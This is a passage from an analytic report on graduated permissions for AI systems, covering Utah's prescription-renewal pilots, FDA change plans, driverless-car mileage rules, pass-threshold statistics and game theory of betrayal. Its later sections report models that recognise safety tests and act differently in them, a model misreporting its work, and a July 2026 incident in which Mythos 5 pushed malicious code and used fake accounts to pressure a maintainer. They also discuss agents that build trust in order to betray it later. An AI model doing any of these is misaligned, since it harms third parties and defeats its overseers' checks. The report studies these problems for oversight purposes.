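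The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials argued that the pilot already met the normal standard of care because a physician reviewed every refill decision in the first phase. They promised that the system would advance only after it had been consistently safe, and they kept the power to change or cancel the pilot. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory.

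This was a reasonable answer to the fear of immediate harm. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months. Doctronic's analysis rated disagreements between the AI and physicians as a minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses against deliberate attempts to trick the system, but the office thought the guardrails made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

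The state's reply was weaker on the later phases, because its main defence was that a physician checks each prescription in advance, and the first phase is meant to determine when to remove that check. Good outcomes with the physician present are evidence about the AI and the physician together. The useful evidence about the AI alone is the record of what it would have sent to the pharmacy if nobody had intervened.

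The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that on 21 May the members present voted unanimously to ratify the letter and seek a joint meeting with the AI office. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), a national association of internists, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The pilot continued, but the state set up a working group with the board, introduced the separate count for each group of medicines, and removed two drugs from the list, including the heart-rhythm drug flecainide.

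Doctronic was still in the first phase in August. Nonalgorithmic, relaying figures that the radio station KUER published in October, reports 2,317 refill requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. If most of those ended in filled prescriptions, the pilot had already passed 250 in total and, under the original count, could have asked to enter the second phase. The office had revised a threshold that the system was likely to reach, which can be a sign of a ratchet, but this revision made the threshold harder to reach.

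Utah's wider programme moved from renewals to first prescriptions before the state had seen an AI renew prescriptions without a physician's prior approval. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, notes that the October pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. The state approved them about two months after Doctronic described its own pilot as still in the first phase. Each new company starts with full physician review, so none inherited a permission that Doctronic had earned.

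### Medical software that changes under a plan agreed in advance

Utah can waive only its own rules. The FDA, which regulates medical devices nationally, has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the Doctronic pilot, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The FDA's own rule for medical software comes closer to automatic advance than anything in Utah.

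A manufacturer that makes a significant change to an authorised device normally has to submit the new version to the FDA and wait for a decision. This suits AI software badly, because its makers may want to retrain it every few months as new data arrive. In December 2022, Congress allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan together with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer may later make the changes it describes without a new submission. The FDA published final guidance on using these plans for AI in December 2024.

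The guidance divides a plan into three parts. The first describes each intended change in enough detail for the FDA to assess it. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing the result and releasing the update. It includes acceptance criteria, the scores that a new version must reach. The third is an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might interact.

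The FDA's 2019 discussion paper on the idea illustrates the limit with hospital software that warns of instability in intensive care patients. The manufacturer plans to retrain the software to produce fewer false alarms without missing more real emergencies, and can release the new version under the plan if it meets the criteria. If the manufacturer then finds that the software can also predict instability 15 minutes before it starts, that is a new claim about what the device does and needs a new review, however good the test results are.

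The FDA exercises its discretion once, at the start. The manufacturer then runs the tests, compares the scores with the criteria and releases the update. No official has to confirm that the new version passed. The manufacturer must not release a version that fails under the plan, and selling a version that departs from the plan can break the law. The agency can inspect the manufacturer's records, but it will usually find a bad update only after patients have been exposed to it.

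Small mistakes in the original criteria can accumulate over successive updates. Suppose a device correctly detects 95 percent of cases, and a plan accepts any update that is no more than one percentage point worse than the previous version. Five updates could each pass while detection falls to 90 percent. A plan can prevent this by also comparing every update with the version the FDA first authorised. The test data need care too, because a manufacturer that tests many versions on the same cases will eventually find one that passes partly by luck.

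This permission is narrower in scope than Utah's. The device must stay within its intended use, and the original version must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes. A plan might let an image-reading program work with additional scanners, but it can't turn that program into one that recommends treatment. The manufacturer gains freedom to change the product but very little freedom to put it to new purposes. By contrast, every phase of the Doctronic agreement reduces human supervision of the same task.

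### California's mileage minimums

California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules for driverless vehicles in April 2026. A company must test its vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before deploying them to the public. In each testing phase, it must drive at least 50,000 test miles, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, before it can apply for the next permit.

Twenty cars driving 100 miles a day would reach 50,000 miles in 25 days, and twenty trucks driving 500 miles a day would reach 500,000 miles in 50 days. These distances are enough to expose common faults, such as trouble with roadworks or emergency vehicles, but far too short to measure the rate of fatal crashes, since human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 80 million miles.

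The mileage minimum is also a running total, like the credit purchases that raise a customer's limits on OpenAI's API. Every mile counts equally, however well the vehicle drove, and crashes don't reduce the total. The application must include a safety case, as Google DeepMind's framework also requires, and department officials assess quality by deciding whether that case is convincing. They can't approve a company that hasn't reached the minimum, and they can refuse one even if it has far exceeded it.

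California's rule therefore combines a numerical minimum with official discretion. Once a company has driven the required distance, it may apply to advance, and officials decide whether the vehicle is safe enough. The minimum protects the public from officials who might be too easily impressed by simulations or a short demonstration, and it gives companies a predictable target. However, a developer with an excellent safety case must still drive the full distance, while one with a weak case may spend months on the road before anyone outside the company has to judge it.

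A company with a deployment permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles still needs separate permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers for rides. The department can also suspend the deployment permit, no matter how many miles the company's vehicles have driven.

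## How much a passed test proves

Utah and California require an AI system to reach a minimum score before it can operate with more freedom, but the score is based on a limited number of cases, so a weak system can pass by luck. Utah's agreement with Legion Health gives enough detail to calculate how often this would happen. In the first stage, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy allows physicians and the AI to disagree on at most four of 250 requests, which keeps agreement above 98 percent.

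### Four disagreements in 250

Suppose that physicians would disagree with the AI in a fixed share *p* of all the cases it might ever handle, and that the 250 cases are independent draws from these. The probability of exactly *k* disagreements is then

C(250, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(250 − *k*)

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases out of 250. The chance of passing is the sum of this expression for *k* = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the true agreement rate is 97 percent, *p* is 0.03 and the five terms are 0.0005, 0.0038, 0.0147, 0.0375 and 0.0717. They add up to 0.128, so a system that is below the standard passes about 13 percent of the time. If the true rate is 99 percent, the sum is 0.892, and a system that is good enough fails about 11 percent of the time.

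| True agreement rate | Chance of passing stage one (at most 4 disagreements in 250) | Chance of passing stage two (at most 9 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 2.7% | under 0.001% |
| 97% | 12.8% | under 0.001% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 89.2% | 45.7% |
| 99.5% | 99.1% | 96.9% |

The second stage is much stricter, and a system that physicians would agree with 97 percent of the time has almost no chance of passing it, even if it passed the first by luck. But in the meantime, the system handles 1,000 requests that physicians review only afterwards, so about 30 decisions that a physician would have disputed take effect before anyone looks at them.

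An AI that passes with four disagreements in 250 scores 98.4 percent, but at 95 percent confidence its true rate could be as low as about 96.4 percent. To show with the same confidence that its true rate is above 98 percent, the AI could have at most one disagreement, and a system with a true rate of 99 percent would then pass only 29 percent of the time. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) similarly reports that approving AI landing controllers on their observed success rate could lead to overconfidence, while a method that accounted for the limited number of trials was much more cautious near the threshold.

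How much a pass proves also depends on the mix of systems that take the test. If half the candidates have a true rate of 97 percent and half have 99 percent, about one in eight of those that pass has the 97 percent rate. If nine in ten candidates have the 97 percent rate, those systems make up 56 percent of the passes.

These figures are optimistic in one respect, because real cases are rarely independent. If 200 of the 250 requests were for the same antidepressant, the test would provide very little evidence about the other drugs on the list.

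### What happens when a system can try again

A system that succeeds on 97 percent of cases has a 12.8 percent chance of passing on any one attempt. If a company may repeat the test as often as it likes, with 250 new cases each time, the chance of at least one pass in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.128)^*n*. That is 24 percent for two attempts, 50 percent for five and 75 percent for ten.

Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, give the same formula for a developer that keeps changing its system between attempts. They study AI agents that analyse data, and they want to limit how often the agents report an effect that isn't there. If every version is too error-prone and each has some fixed chance of passing anyway, the chance that at least one passes approaches certainty as the number of versions grows. In one earlier experiment they cite,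 a single change, replacing Claude Sonnet 3.5 with Claude Haiku 3.5, raised an agent's estimated error rate from 8.2 to 78 percent.

Reusing the same test cases is another problem. Sun and colleagues construct an extreme example in which a new version copies a sound method's decisions on every stored case and reports an effect on all other data. It passes the benchmark perfectly but, on that other data, is wrong whenever there is no effect.

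Medical statisticians call a gradual decline in performance over successive updates bio-creep. In simulations from *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), it occurred regularly under approval policies that did not control the error rate. Policies that controlled the error rate limited the decline and still approved most of the useful updates.

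Without a lower threshold, a system can gain permissions by luck and never lose them. Suppose a regulator tests a 97 percent system on 250 new cases every quarter and raises its permission by one level each time it passes. Over five years, the system would gain between two and three levels by chance. If it also lost a level whenever it scored below 97 percent, which means eight or more disagreements, it would gain a level in 13 percent of quarters and lose one in 48 percent, so it would spend most of its time at or near the lowest level. Under the same rule, a 99 percent system would gain a level in 89 percent of quarters and lose one in only 0.4 percent, so the lower threshold would barely affect it.

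### Harms too rare to appear in the test

Disagreements are common enough to count, but a test can easily end before a rare and serious harm has happened once. If each case independently has a probability *p* of serious harm, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives very nearly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Under this "rule of three", rates of up to about 3/*n* remain compatible with the data at 95 percent confidence after *n* cases without the harm.

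Legion's first two stages cover 1,250 requests. Even if none of them leads to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as 0.24 percent, or 240 in every 100,000 renewals. This limit is slightly too low, because physicians check the first 250 cases before the prescriptions go out. The limit rises to 0.3 percent if we count only the 1,000 that take effect without prior review.

The true rate may be far lower, but 1,250 clean cases are too few to show that. A harm that affects one patient in 10,000 has an 88 percent chance of never appearing in them. Ruling out a rate that high at 95 percent confidence would take about 30,000 clean cases.

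*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. Its benchmarks were the 2013 rates for human drivers of 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

| What test driving has to show, at 95 percent confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
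| The rate, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20 percent below the human one, with an 80 percent chance of detecting this | 11 billion | 161 million |

A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release. If a company drove California's minimum of 50,000 test miles without a crash, its true crash rate could still be as high as 60 per million miles, about 30 times the reported rate for human drivers.

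Ten years later, Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has nearly driven the shortest of the distances needed to draw conclusions about deaths. It had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injury or death. The second figure represents about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected from the human benchmark.

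This is strong evidence on injuries. Waymo needed fewer miles than you might expect from the table because an 82 percent reduction is much easier to detect than a 20 percent one. Waymo says it still hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. The 275 million miles applies only if there are no deaths, and one death would raise it to about 435 million.

An outside analysis also favours Waymo, though by a smaller margin. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, it found 68 percent fewer per mile than for human drivers. Waymo's crash rate ranged from 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix to 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample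 was small.

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako and colleagues object that Kalra and Paddock's method leaves out what engineers know before the first test drive. Their alternative starts from a limited prior claim, such as 90 percent confidence that a car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. It then calculates the least favourable conclusion consistent with both that claim and the mileage. By their formula, this claim would reduce the required 275 million miles without a death to about 69 million. If the prior confidence were only 10 percent, the requirement would rise to about 476 million. The comparison is rough because the two methods define confidence differently, but it shows that the requirement depends heavily on the prior claim, which a developer benefits from making strong.

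### Why a pass does not carry over to a wider permission

All of these calculations assume that future cases will resemble the test cases. A wider permission often breaks that assumption, because its purpose is to allow something new.

Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five metropolitan areas, none of which gets appreciable snow. In July 2026, Waymo was preparing to start driverless operation in Denver, which has snowy winters. No number of miles in Phoenix can show how its cars handle ice. The comparison also combines miles from many versions of the software. Besides considering past mileage, Waymo evaluates each new software release before deployment and opens driverless rides in a new city to its own employees first. Zhao and colleagues treat a major update or a move to another country as something that may change the failure rate. The old miles then count only as far as the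 assessor can justify a link between the failure rates before and after the change.

Measurement researchers treat this problem as one of validity. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) distinguishes content validity, which is whether a test covers everything it is supposed to measure, from predictive validity, which is whether the score predicts performance in real use. A test of prescription renewals has low content validity for first prescriptions because it doesn't test diagnosis. Adding more renewal cases would make the score more precise but wouldn't improve its content validity.

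Published AI benchmarks often don't show how precise their results are. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles by Bean and colleagues, which found that only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) warns that organisations without their own evaluators rely on scores that look rigorous but offer little guidance on where a particular deployment will fail.

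One remedy is to limit the claim from the start. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that each study state the population, task, organisation and AI version its findings should hold for, and what further evidence would be needed to extend them. A regulator could put the same list into a permission, so that extending it to children or a new drug class would require new tests.

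Less supervision makes mistakes harder to find as well as harder to stop. If an AI makes 10 dangerous errors in 10,000 cases and physicians review a random 5 percent of the cases, there is a 60 percent chance that they will see none of the errors.

Adversaries are a more serious problem for this kind of statistics, because they choose which requests to send. A model might fail on only one request in a million, but an attacker who finds that request can repeat and share it. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that passing a set of targeted tests does not prove that a system is robust, although finding a failure proves that it isn't. Developers often use as few as 10 to 50 such tests.

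Attackers may also have more resources than the testers did. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites an analysis of cybersecurity tests in which models kept improving as they processed more text, up to 50 million tokens (words or parts of words). Most such tests therefore probably underestimate what a model can do without a tight token limit. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists criteria for an evaluation that generalises to real use, including a check for this where it could affect the results.

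### Setting a sounder threshold

A longer test can reduce most of these errors. If the test had 1,000 cases and allowed at most 12 disagreements, a 98 percent system would pass less than 4 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent in Legion's first stage. A 99 percent system would still pass 79 percent of the time. A regulator could require more cases when a wrong pass could do more harm, such as 250 for a skin cream and many thousands for a drug with dangerous side effects.

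A sequential test lets a company keep adding cases until the evidence is strong enough. An ordinary significance test doesn't work for this because someone who checks the result after every case will eventually get a false positive. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains the sequential test as a bet against the hypothesis that the system is not good enough. The bet is fair if that hypothesis is true, so large winnings are evidence against it.

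To test for agreement above 98 percent, a regulator could start with a stake of 1 and multiply it by 0.99/0.98 after each agreement and by 0.01/0.02 after each disagreement. The system passes when the stake reaches 20. If the system's true agreement rate is 98 percent or lower, its chance of ever passing is at most 1 in 20, however long the test runs and however often anyone checks. A system with no disagreements would pass after 296 cases, and each disagreement adds about 68 more. A system that truly agrees 99 percent of the time would need about 960 cases on average, nearly four times the number in Legion's first stage. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) explains that this method is a form of the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in the 1940s.

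The simplest protection against retries is to limit their number. A 97 percent system that may attempt Legion's first stage only twice has a 24 percent chance of passing, which is still high but doesn't keep growing. Sun and colleagues instead divide a fixed error budget among all future attempts. Apart from a small reserve, the first version gets about 61 percent of the budget, the second 15 percent and the third 7 percent. The shares keep shrinking so that their total never exceeds the budget.

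If Legion's first stage limited the total chance of passing a system with 98 percent agreement to 5 percent across all attempts, the AI would need a perfect score on 250 cases at its first attempt. By the third attempt, a perfect score on 250 cases would not be enough, and the AI would need 282 agreements in a row. A company would do better to use a larger sample, which would allow a few disagreements.

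Sun and colleagues tested their method on two AI agents, one that compares drug products and one that decides whether to launch new app features. The target error rate was at most 5 percent. When the developer deployed every update unchecked, the rates reached 9.8 and 18.3 percent. With the error budget and newly simulated data for each version, they stayed at or below 4.5 percent. The agents also kept 82 and 96 percent of the ability to detect real effects that they would have had if updates had been selected ideally. The guarantee covers only the kinds of data that the validators thought to simulate.

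Some evidence can come only from use, so measurement has to continue after the permission widens. In one version of this, which safety engineers call "confidence bootstrapping", a developer first deploys a few vehicles to limit early risk, then expands as safe operation supports stronger claims. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) cites an argument by Bishop and colleagues that this practice is inevitable because no practical amount of testing can provide enough confidence in advance. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version, in which a cautious estimate of the chance of operating without failure over the next period determines how far deployment may expand.

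Conditions can also change during the measurement. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the usual ways of controlling errors over many approvals assume that the source and conditions of the data stay the same. Hospitals start using new scanners and treating new kinds of patients, so an error budget that was sound at the start may not remain sound.

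Continued measurement also requires the right data. In the United States, companies that run driverless cars must report crashes to the federal regulator, but they don't have to report how many miles they drive. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, so the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety could not calculate how often other companies' cars crash. The institute's president said the current system was not good enough to monitor a large-scale expansion.

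## Behaving well in order to be trusted with more

A larger sample reduces the error that comes from chance, but it doesn't help if the party under test behaves well only to pass. A good record is evidence of reliability only if an unreliable party would probably have produced a worse one. Suppose a regulator thinks an applicant is as likely to be reliable as not, and that an unreliable applicant gets through any one month without a violation with probability *r*. After *n* clean months, the probability that the applicant is reliable is

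1 / (1 + *r*^*n*)

If *r* is 0.9, twenty clean months raise this probability from 50 to 89 percent. But an unreliable applicant that knows it is being tested, and can control its own conduct, will behave well every month. Then *r* is 1, and the probability stays at 50 percent however long the record grows.

### When it pays to cash in a reputation

In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), the economist Joel Sobel studied an informant who repeatedly advises a decision-maker. The informant may be a friend, who wants the same outcome as the decision-maker, or an enemy, who wants the opposite, and the decision-maker can tell which only from the results of the advice. An enemy who lies about something small gains little and loses all future influence. So, roughly, the enemy tells the truth until the gain from lying exceeds the remaining value of being believed. Until then, even an enemy's advice is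 useful, which helps explain why people enter long-term arrangements without binding contracts.

The same reasoning applies to levels of permission. Suppose continued good conduct is worth 10 to an agent, and it loses all of that if it betrays once. Betrayal would gain it 4 at level 1, 8 at level 2 and 12 at level 3. The agent behaves perfectly at levels 1 and 2, where betrayal would gain it less than 10, and betrays at level 3. An honest agent would have produced the same record at the first two levels, so a regulator would learn nothing more by extending them from 100 cases to 10,000. A borrower who repays small loans until the lender raises the limit, and then defaults, follows this pattern.

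A party can also betray trust only occasionally. *Trust and betrayals* (Pei, 2021) models a patient player who needs the trust of short-sighted opponents but gains by betraying them. If the player could commit to a strategy in advance, the best one would be to betray them sometimes but honour their trust often enough to keep it. Performance thresholds leave some room for this. If a threshold tolerates failures in 2 percent of cases, a party that can choose when to fail may use all of those failures where it gains most.

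### Starting small as a filter

Joel Watson's work gives more reason for optimism about gradual permission. In *Starting small and renegotiation*, Watson (1999) considers two partners who are unsure of each other's motives. They jointly set the stakes of the relationship, and each decides whether to cooperate or betray. In *Starting Small and Commitment*, Watson finds that the most efficient arrangements generally begin with low stakes that grow over time, and that good partners are quickly distinguished from bad ones. Two good partners can end up cooperating however pessimistic they were at first, because a small enough first step does little harm if it goes wrong.

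In an example group of 100 agents, 80 never betray, 15 value continued good conduct at 3, and 5 value it at 10. The payoffs from betrayal are the same as before, and any agent that betrays loses its permission.

| Level | Betrayal pays | Agents admitted | Agents that betray | Share admitted that would betray at this level or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 100 | 15 | 20% |
| 2 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 5.9% |
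| 3 | 12 | 85 | 5 | 5.9% |

Level 1 removes the 15 impatient agents while a betrayal does the least harm. If each betrayal harms the public as much as it benefits the agent, the total loss is 120, compared with 240 if all 100 agents had started at level 3. But level 2 removes nobody, and the five patient agents betray at level 3, where the harm is greatest. More steps between levels 2 and 3 wouldn't stop them. To do that, the regulator would have to limit what level 3 allows, make continued trust worth more than 12, or add a penalty of more than 2.

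Sobel's and Watson's conclusions differ mainly because of what a bad partner gains by waiting. Suppose the partner gains 10 times the current stakes by betraying and 1 times the stakes by cooperating, and values a gain in the next round at 80 percent of the same gain now. Waiting one round is worthwhile only if the stakes grow by more than 12.5 percent, because 1 + 0.8 × 10 × 1.125 = 10. With slower growth, the bad partner betrays at once and is filtered out. If the partner values next-round gains at 90 percent, any growth makes waiting worthwhile. A schedule that filters out impatient applicants may therefore lead patient ones to delay betrayal.

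Regulators, not applicants, usually control the schedule, which is closer to the model in *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022), where one side sets the size of the project in each period and the other cooperates or betrays. *Gradualism in a principal agent interaction* adds that if the stakes are high enough at the start, an agent has no reason to protect its reputation, because the future is worth too little compared with the present. A slow start is therefore valuable even though it can't prove good intentions.

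### Whether AI models act differently in tests

An AI model could build a reputation in this way only if it recognised tests, behaved better in them than elsewhere, and did so because it wanted more freedom later. There is growing evidence that models recognise tests, but the evidence that this changes their behaviour is mixed. There is very little evidence that any model behaves well in order to gain permission.

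In June 2026, Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had gone in a few months from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models. The findings came from the lab Neo Research. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models. The reasoning of DeepSeek's model included a statement that a scenario was probably fictional.

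Models can, unexpectedly, behave worse in safety tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in safety tests with the same models making comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. The tests were long tasks in which an agent ran into a warning, a restriction or some other obstacle. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the evaluation's purpose moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions. The models that most often wrote down a wrong purpose had the largest gaps between tests and real use. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would respect in real use.

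A smaller experiment found the more familiar effect, that a model behaves better when told it is being tested, in a newer model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong author peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting shortcut. When the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 7 percent of the time, down from 34 percent, while Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The added line partly revealed what the test measured, so this doesn't contradict Hsu and Arnesen's finding that merely announcing a test changes little. The author spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also took almost no shortcuts in most of the author's other tests, but in some cases it misreported what its solutions did.

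### The replay of the July incident

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, has the most detailed evidence on a single incident of a model behaving badly during a test. In July 2026, the institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm followed.

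The institute's researchers then replayed the incident in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). They restarted the model just before it submitted the code and made up to 16 edits to the summary of its earlier work, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

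Five of the six other models in this experiment also frequently attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that an attack would do harm. A regulator who based a permission on a model's answers about its limits would have learned little about how it would behave in a long task.

The researchers also gave eight models 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party. They read the models' reasoning to see why some held back.

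| Model | Tried to deliver an attack | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

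GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect scores, but GPT-5.5 mostly refrained from attacking because an attack looked too difficult. Its record could get worse if it became more capable or the task became easier, and wider permissions often make it easier.

The improvement from Mythos 5 to Anthropic's later models is harder to interpret. Mythos 5 said it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it would keep to its intended goals and limits, in only 2 percent of runs. The newer models said this far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the lower attack rates to better alignment, because the models may have recognised the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the change.

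A rough calculation suggests that recognition would have to be almost complete to explain the whole drop. If Mythos 5.1 still attacked in 60 percent of the scenarios it failed to recognise as tests, and never in the rest, it would have to recognise all but one in 200 for the overall rate to be 0.3 percent. That seems unlikely, although a model may recognise a test without writing this down. If it recognised only 90 percent, the overall rate would be 6 percent, and a tester would see a tenfold improvement even though the model's conduct outside recognised tests hadn't changed.

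Other kinds of awareness can make a model look worse than it is. Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and a model that thinks its target is imaginary may attack when it otherwise wouldn't. This makes its 32 percent attack rate hard to compare with its record in OpenAI's own trap tests, where it never attacked the surrounding systems. Even so, the attacks violated Astra's instructions.

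In the incident, Mythos 5 behaved nothing like Sobel's patient enemy, who would have behaved perfectly while the institute was watching. It often produced poor arguments that the maintainer was simulated, and these always favoured continuing. Järviniemi and colleagues think the likely cause is a bias towards completing the assigned task, though they acknowledge their evidence is indirect.

### How people come to trust an agent

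Most permissions for AI agents expand when individual users decide to trust the agent more, without a regulator or a formal threshold. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, users must approve every action by default but can turn on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent.

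More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from the moment the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step but actively monitor the agent and intervene when something goes wrong.

This explanation is plausible, but the two rates measure different kinds of control. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt. With automatic approval, interruption is the main way left to stop the agent, so the rate could rise even if users watched less closely. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. In Anthropic's sample, users interrupted to supply missing context or corrections in 32 percent of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or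 doing too much in 17 percent.

The people who reach 750 sessions may be those for whom the agent worked well, since anyone with bad early results could have stopped using it. Some of the increase may also reflect a preference for fewer prompts. But among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

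Data from Anthropic's API give more cause for concern about high stakes. Humans were involved in some way in 87 percent of the actions agents took on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on highly complex ones. Checking each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people supervise less on the tasks that are hardest to judge. However, only 0.8 percent of all actions appeared to be irreversible. Claude made these classifications itself, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering.

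### Making a good record more informative

Unannounced tests can deter betrayal if the agent can't tell them from real opportunities. In the three-level example, if the regulator catches every real betrayal, an agent that betrays at level 3 gains 12 and loses 10 when the opportunity is real, but gains nothing and loses 10 when it is a test. The agent therefore expects to lose by betraying once more than one in six opportunities is a test. If the regulator catches no real betrayals, more than 54 percent of the opportunities would have to be tests.

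Making such tests both realistic and safe is difficult. The July evaluation was realistic partly because the model had access to the real internet, which is also how it reached real people. A simulation avoids this risk but is easier for the model to recognise. Järviniemi and colleagues had to leave Astra out of their first experiment because it suspected the simulation too often. Comparing test results with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen do, at least shows how far a test can be trusted, but data on real use under the higher permission exist only after somebody has granted it.

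Researchers can use interpretability to check a model without relying on what it writes. They find the internal activity that occurs when the model recognises a test, suppress it and run the test again. If the model then behaves badly much more often, it may have been behaving well because it recognised the test. This method works only if the researchers have found the right activity, and suppressing it may change the model's behaviour for unrelated reasons.

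Monitoring after the permission widens addresses betrayal more directly, as long as it catches enough cases. If the regulator catches only half of all betrayals, the agent's expected loss from betrayal falls from 10 to 5, and betrayal benefits the agent as early as level 2. If the regulator catches 80 percent, an added penalty of more than 5 would deter betrayal even at level 3.

Monitoring may be getting harder, though. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK institute (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. A false justification that convinces a model may also convince a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, so independent checks on the monitors are useful. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose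 that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims, such as that monitors cover every internal deployment. A first pilot is planned with OpenAI.

Most systems that face a permission test today may not be trying to earn more permissions. Software that flags abnormal X-rays, for example, doesn't behave well in order to get a future licence. The evidence on more general models is also fairly reassuring. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and found no confirmed case. But the company that builds a system does want the permission, and it chooses which version to submit, when to submit it and how hard to look for problems afterwards.

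## Credit scoring: cut-offs, automatic limit increases and cuts

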